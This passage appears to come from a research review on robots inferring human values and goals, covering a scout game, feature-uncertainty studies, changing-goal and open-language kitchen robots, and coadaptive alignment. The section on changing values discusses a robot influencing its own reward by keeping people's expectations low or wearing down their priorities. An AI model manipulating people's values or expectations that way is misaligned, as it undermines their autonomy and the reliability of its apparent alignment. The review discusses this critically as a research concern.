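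A robot can also match someone's values without recommending what she would have chosen. The adviser has information about the likely threats that the participant lacks, so it could share her priorities exactly and still tell her to use the armoured robot at a site she thinks is safe. As a wider application, the researchers give the example of a rehabilitation robot that must balance a patient's pain against long-term recovery. A patient who skips the hard exercises may care more about comfort, or may not know how much the exercises would help. If the robot treats every skipped exercise as evidence of her values, it will recommend an easier programme in both cases.

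## How far the results carry beyond a few fixed goals

The scouts had to learn how much weight the commander gave each of four goals. The designers chose the goals, and her weights stayed the same throughout the game. Researchers have since relaxed some of these conditions, usually one at a time, but mostly with simulated people, and they have not tracked both gaps together.

### Why ten goals are harder than four

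There are 24 ways to rank four goals and 3,628,800 ways to rank ten. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possibilities. Finding the right order takes at least 4.6 bits for four goals and 21.8 for ten. The commander's three answers give the scouts up to 3 bits a round, so in principle the scouts could rank four goals in two rounds and ten in eight. The 48 answers in a 16-round game would be enough to rank 16 goals.

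Learning percentages doesn't change this much. In steps of five points, there are 1,771 ways (10.8 bits) to divide 100 per cent among four goals and about 10 million ways (23.3 bits) to divide it among ten. The number of possibilities is therefore not the main barrier. The scouts received about ten times as many answers as the minimum for ranking four goals, yet their average tau was only 0.2 to 0.5.

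One real barrier is that people's answers don't always fit their values. Information theory gives the smallest number of answers that could reliably identify the order, even with ideal questions:

| Answers that fit her values | Bits per answer | Answers needed for four goals | Answers needed for ten goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 22 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 9 | 42 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 17 | 79 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 160 | about 750 |

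If 80 per cent of the commander's answers fit her values, a 16-round game could be long enough for four goals but not for ten. The scouts' questions are also far from ideal. When the scouts propose a route they are 90 per cent sure she will accept, even a perfectly reliable answer gives them only 0.47 bits of information on average.

More answers don't help the scouts tell apart the weights of two goals that always rise and fall together. Suppose every detour to a circuit also uncovers new tiles, in a fixed proportion. A commander with 50 per cent on devices and 10 per cent on exploration might then give the same answers as one with those weights reversed. The scouts could learn only the combined weight. Four goals have 6 pairs that could overlap in this way, and ten goals have 45.

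*Robots That Know What to Ask* found a milder version of this in simulations of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The simulated teacher paid attention to three features and ignored the fourth, the cup's height above the table. The robot still scored well on its first attempt, apparently because movements that suited the other three features also tended to keep the cup low. It could do this without having learned that height mattered, but might fail in a room where those movements no longer kept the cup low.

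A longer list of goals also makes the person's estimate harder to measure. Players in the scout game set four sliders about eight times, so with ten goals they would have 80 settings to make instead of 32. The average weight would be 10 per cent, and moving one slider would shift the nine others. Players with full explanations already spent about two minutes on each round. If they became tired and set the sliders carelessly, they would seem to understand the scouts poorly. Researchers could ask only for the three goals that seem most important to the scouts, or have players predict the next route, but either method would reveal less of what players believe.

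### A goal that isn't on the robot's list

Suppose the commander also wants the scouts to stay off farmland, which isn't one of their four goals. In the earlier worked example, when she refused a quick route, the scouts lowered their weight on time from 0.25 to 0.19 and raised their weight on devices to 0.29. If she had refused only because the route crossed a field, they would have made the same changes, because they can interpret her answers only in terms of the goals they already have. She might realize what they were missing, but she couldn't tell them, because there would be no slider for farmland.

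*Robots That Know What to Ask* deals with a related but easier problem, in which the robot has the right feature on its list but people's demonstrations reveal little about how much they care about it. For example, someone guiding a robot arm might always keep a cup upright but move it past a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup.

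The researchers represent this with a separate rationality coefficient for each feature. The probability that she demonstrates a path *τ* is:

*P*(*τ*) ∝ exp(*β*₁*θ*₁*φ*₁(*τ*) + *β*₂*θ*₂*φ*₂(*τ*) + …)

Here *φ*ᵢ(*τ*) measures feature *i* along the path, *θ*ᵢ is its weight, and *β*ᵢ describes how reliably she attends to it. If either *θ*ᵢ or *β*ᵢ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula, so the demonstrations alone can't show whether she doesn't care about the feature or isn't attending to it. The robot therefore looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. It tells her which feature it is unsure about and asks her to demonstrate again with that feature in mind.

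Twelve people tried this with a real Franka robot arm, which they guided by hand. Each gave additional demonstrations in three conditions, with two tasks per condition and three demonstrations per task. The robot asked for demonstrations without any guidance, after showing its current best attempt, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's choice of paths, on a scale from 0 for the worst available path to 1 for the best:

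| Before the demonstrations, the robot | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| showed its current best attempt | −0.016 |
| named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but it was only about 4 per cent of the scale. Most of it seems to come from how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot relied on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for everything else. When the researchers had it treat all demonstrations alike, its reward fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When they applied the selective weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

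Still, the selective weighting makes sense only if people attend to the named feature, and the robot's explanation made this much more likely. Nearly everyone who heard it reported emphasizing that feature, while people who had only watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the problem. This robot told people what would be useful to teach, whereas a level-2 scout assumes that the commander is teaching it something useful.

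These reports are also the study's only evidence about the person's view of the robot. They give some idea of whether people knew what the robot was unsure about, but the researchers didn't ask what weights people thought it was using. The researchers told participants about all four features in advance, and the explanation always named the right one, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a robot that asked about the wrong feature. The explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred the robot's attempt and two preferred no guidance.

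In another set of simulations, the robot started with eight features, including its distance from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge which features a typical person would consider necessary, and the robot ignored the rest. This reduced the number of combinations it might have to consider from 256 to 16. However, the researchers told the model to reject any feature whose relevance was unclear, so the robot could ignore a feature that mattered to someone with an unusual concern. The simulations didn't test this, because the simulated people never cared about the four extra objects.

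### A goal that changes midway

A robot that expects a fixed goal can be slow to notice when someone changes her mind. Suppose a robot starts with even odds that a cook is making soup or salad, then sees ten actions that each favour soup by two to one. The odds are now 1,024 to 1 for soup. If the cook switches to salad, the robot will have to see ten equally informative actions favouring salad before the odds are even again.

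The robot can recover faster if it allows for a change at every step. If it assumes a 5 per cent chance of a switch at each step, it would favour salad after three contrary actions. But it would never become more than about 95 per cent sure of soup, even if she never changed her mind. These numbers are invented, but Recursive Bayesian, an established method for tracking changing goals, also allows for a change at each step.

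Another difficulty is deciding which past actions still matter after a person changes goals. Chopped vegetables are useful for both stew and salad, so a robot that forgets everything loses useful evidence. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built a robot that keeps several guesses about which of the person's past actions belong to her current recipe. If none of these guesses fits a recipe the robot knows, it concludes that she has changed her goal. It then looks for a group of actions that does fit, first dropping those that the fewest recipes use. While it is still uncertain, it does jobs that many recipes need, like the kitchen robot described earlier.

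The researchers tested the robot in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes. The simulated person could start any recipe and switch to any other, which gives 870 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times. In one version she made no mistakes, and in another she had a 10 per cent chance of a mistake at every step. She changed her mind at most once. The new robot recognized the second recipe sooner than Recursive Bayesian did and wasted fewer steps. When the person kept to one recipe, both robots usually stopped guessing wrongly about halfway through.

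Ghose and colleagues' only physical test was a demonstration with a researcher as the cook. She began a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new robot soon detected the change, fetched oatmeal and added fruit. Recursive Bayesian had difficulty recognizing the parfait until the last step. Neither the simulation nor the demonstration included a measure of what the person thought the robot believed.

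A change in the commander's weights would be harder to detect than a change of recipe. Putting yogurt in a glass doesn't fit the smoothie recipe, but no single refusal rules out a set of weights, because the scouts allow for occasional mistakes by the commander. The scouts would still respond to the change, since their learning rule adjusts most after unexpected answers. But they keep no record of how certain their earlier estimates were, so they couldn't tell a change of mind from a run of careless answers.

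Researchers could test this in the scout game by changing the percentages on the player's panel halfway through. They would still know the true values at every point. The change would also help show whether players read the scouts' beliefs or just copy their own panels onto the sliders. Right after the change, the panel would show the new values while the scouts were still acting on their estimate of the old ones. A player who copied the panel would become much less accurate, but one who understood the scouts would not.

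### Goals in open language

The changing-goals robot needs a complete list of recipes and many worked-out ways to make each one. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The person says something like "I want something sweet and healthy" and starts cooking. A language model proposes dishes that fit both her words and her actions, and revises the list as she continues. The robot plans a few steps ahead and favours actions that suit many of those dishes.

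The robot can also ask a question, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled, which would distinguish oatmeal from a parfait. It asks only if its uncertainty outweighs the penalty for interrupting her. That penalty is highest just after a question and falls over time, so the robot doesn't keep interrupting her.

The researchers ran 967 simulations, with recipes averaging 22.7 steps:

| How the robot inferred the dish | First guess right | Right dish in top three | Extra steps |
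|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| Small language model, without planning | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| Dialogue only | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| Words and actions, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| Words and actions, with questions (small model) | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| Words and actions, with questions (larger model) | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

When the new robot asked no questions, its first guess was hardly better than the dialogue-only robot's, but it wasted far fewer steps. The right dish was usually among its top three guesses, and it could often help without knowing which of them was correct. Asking about two questions on average raised the accuracy of its first guess by 18 to 21 percentage points.

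Some of the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. Ghose and colleagues report that with questions, the robot made its last wrong guess within the first 6 to 7 per cent of the task. If so, its first guess should have been right at least 93 per cent of the time, but the reported figure is 75 to 79 per cent. The robot using the small model also guessed less accurately with the full list of 30 recipes (64.0 per cent) than without it (75.2 per cent), though it took fewer extra steps with the list. The number of extra steps is probably the safer measure of how useful the robot was.

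The robot had to infer open-ended goals, but the researchers drew those goals from a fixed set. Every simulated person cooked one of 30 recipes and described it with two preferences from a list of 50. In three small trials with a real robot, participants from the research group who hadn't worked on the project could choose their own dishes. One asked for "something quick" and started a smoothie, and the robot began blending before all the ingredients were there. Another asked for "something healthy", and the robot worked out that they wanted a salad after asking whether they would use a pan or a bowl. The method assumes that people don't change their goals. Ghose and colleagues leave people's reactions to the robot's questions for future work, and they did not measure what participants thought the robot believed.

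A robot that knows what someone is cooking may still not know what she values. If she asks for a healthy breakfast, the robot can't tell from her request how much longer she would cook to make it healthier. The researchers set the importance of the stated preferences themselves, so the robot had no way to learn such trade-offs. Letting people describe goals in their own words removes the need to name the goals in advance, but the robot would still have to learn how much each one matters.

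### When the interaction changes the person's values

Working with a robot can also change a person's priorities. A commander might come to care more about suspicious devices after the scouts repeatedly point them out, or less after a dozen false alarms. In the scout game, the researchers would count such a change as an error, because the percentages on the player's panel stay fixed.

Without a fixed panel, a smaller gap no longer shows that the robot has learned. Suppose a person initially puts 60 per cent of the weight on devices and the robot estimates 40. There are several ways to close the gap:

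| What happens | Person's final weight | Robot's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The robot learns her original weight | 60 | 60 |
| They meet halfway | 50 | 50 |
| She adopts the robot's weight | 40 | 40 |

The final gap is zero each time, and the person may also be right about what the robot believes. All three robots are perfect when judged by her current values, but the last one has learned nothing when judged by her original values. Her original values aren't always the right standard, though. She might have good reasons to lower the weight if she learned that most of the devices were harmless, whereas the same change would be a failure if the scouts simply wore her down.

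Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose that robots should explicitly model their effect on people. The paper appeared in the track for speculative ideas at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, and doesn't test the full proposal. In their framework, the state of the world includes both the task and the person's hidden mental state, such as trust, comfort and expectations, and each action by the robot can change both. The robot has to balance a reward for progress on the task against another for the person's satisfaction. For example, it might work more slowly for a while to regain someone's trust.

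This gives the robot some influence over its own reward. Tsoi and colleagues note that satisfaction often depends on whether a result exceeds expectations, and suggest that a robot might sometimes pleasantly surprise people whose expectations are low. But a robot could also please people by keeping their expectations low. They acknowledge that any robot able to improve someone's mental state can also worsen it, a problem they call "influential inseparability". They argue that modelling this influence would at least let designers limit it, for instance by restricting how quickly the robot can change someone's trust.

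Tsoi and colleagues' preliminary evidence comes from students told to steer a Boston Dynamics Spot robot either competently or incompetently while others watched. The observers didn't know which instruction the driver had received, but their competence ratings correlated with it at 0.69. This shows that a robot's movements affect how capable people think it is, but doesn't show that the movements affect what people value. The framework also keeps the reward rule fixed, and Tsoi and colleagues leave models of long-term changes in people's preferences to future work.

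Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, tested mutual adaptation, but without human participants. In their main task, an AI agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid and sees only the nine squares around it, while a simulated human sees the whole map and sends short messages to guide it. When both could adapt to each other, they reached the destination 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.3 per cent when only the agent could adapt.

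The simulated human was a neural network trained together with the agent, so the comparison shows that two networks trained to cooperate do better than one network trained to work with a fixed partner. Li and Song also report a "mutual adaptation rate" of 89.6 per cent for the adaptive pair, against 27.2 per cent for the other pair, but they had prevented one member of the other pair from adapting. When they varied parts of the system in further tests, the best version succeeded only 15.6 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the main result of 85.5 per cent.

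Both networks received the same reward for reaching the destination, and they developed a better way of communicating. The gains, if they are real, don't involve a change in values. Li and Song acknowledge that they used only simulated humans and don't know how such pairs would develop beyond episodes of 80 steps.

To study changing values, researchers would need to measure people's priorities before, during and after their work with the robot, using tasks the robot couldn't influence. They could also randomly assign people to robots with different starting estimates of their priorities. If people who worked with a robot that favoured speed later valued speed more than those who worked with one that favoured caution did, the researchers would know that the robots had influenced them. To tell whether people had learned something or just given in, they would have to ask people for their reasons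 and check whether the change lasted.

### From the game to other settings

Most of these studies also assume that a weighted sum can represent what someone wants, but some ordinary preferences don't fit this form. Suppose one plan scores 10 for time and 0 for devices, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 5 on both. A commander may well prefer the balanced plan. But under any set of weights, its total is halfway between the other two, so it can never be the single best choice. Scouts that learned from her answers would keep adjusting the weights without finding a set that explained her preference. A designer could add a feature that rewards balance, but would first have to realize that she wanted balance.

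The scout experiment also lasted only one session. People who work with a robot every day might become better at reading it, or they might stop paying attention to its explanations. They would also have time to notice patterns in its mistakes. A single session can't show which effects would be stronger. The questions about the scouts' beliefs also probably made players pay more attention, and such questions wouldn't normally be part of the job.

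It is unclear whether explanations would help people who, unlike these students, found the rules confusing. They might need the explanations more but also find them harder to follow. However, the final sample of 135 people was large for this kind of research. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed 77 reports on people and artificial agents adapting to each other, all from before 2024. Of the first 70 entries in its table, 47 list a sample of at least one, with a median of 18, and only five list 100 or more. Many of the other 23 are theoretical papers.

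Experiments on two-way adaptation in general are fairly common, but most are small. They range from maze games to interfaces controlled by muscle signals, and a study can count as two-way without measuring anyone's values. McKinlay and colleagues found that research on value alignment up to November 2023 mostly proposed new methods and ways of thinking about the problem. Together, the two reviews suggest that experiments measuring value inference in both directions were rare, though neither set out to count them.

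Mistakes by a physical robot aren't necessarily more serious than mistakes in a browser game. In the open-language kitchen, the liquids were coloured beads, and the researchers had modified the appliances to run without heat or blades, so participants could safely let the robot make a mistake and see what it did next. If a mistake could burn someone, participants might stop the robot much sooner, which would protect them but give them fewer chances to see what it had misunderstood.
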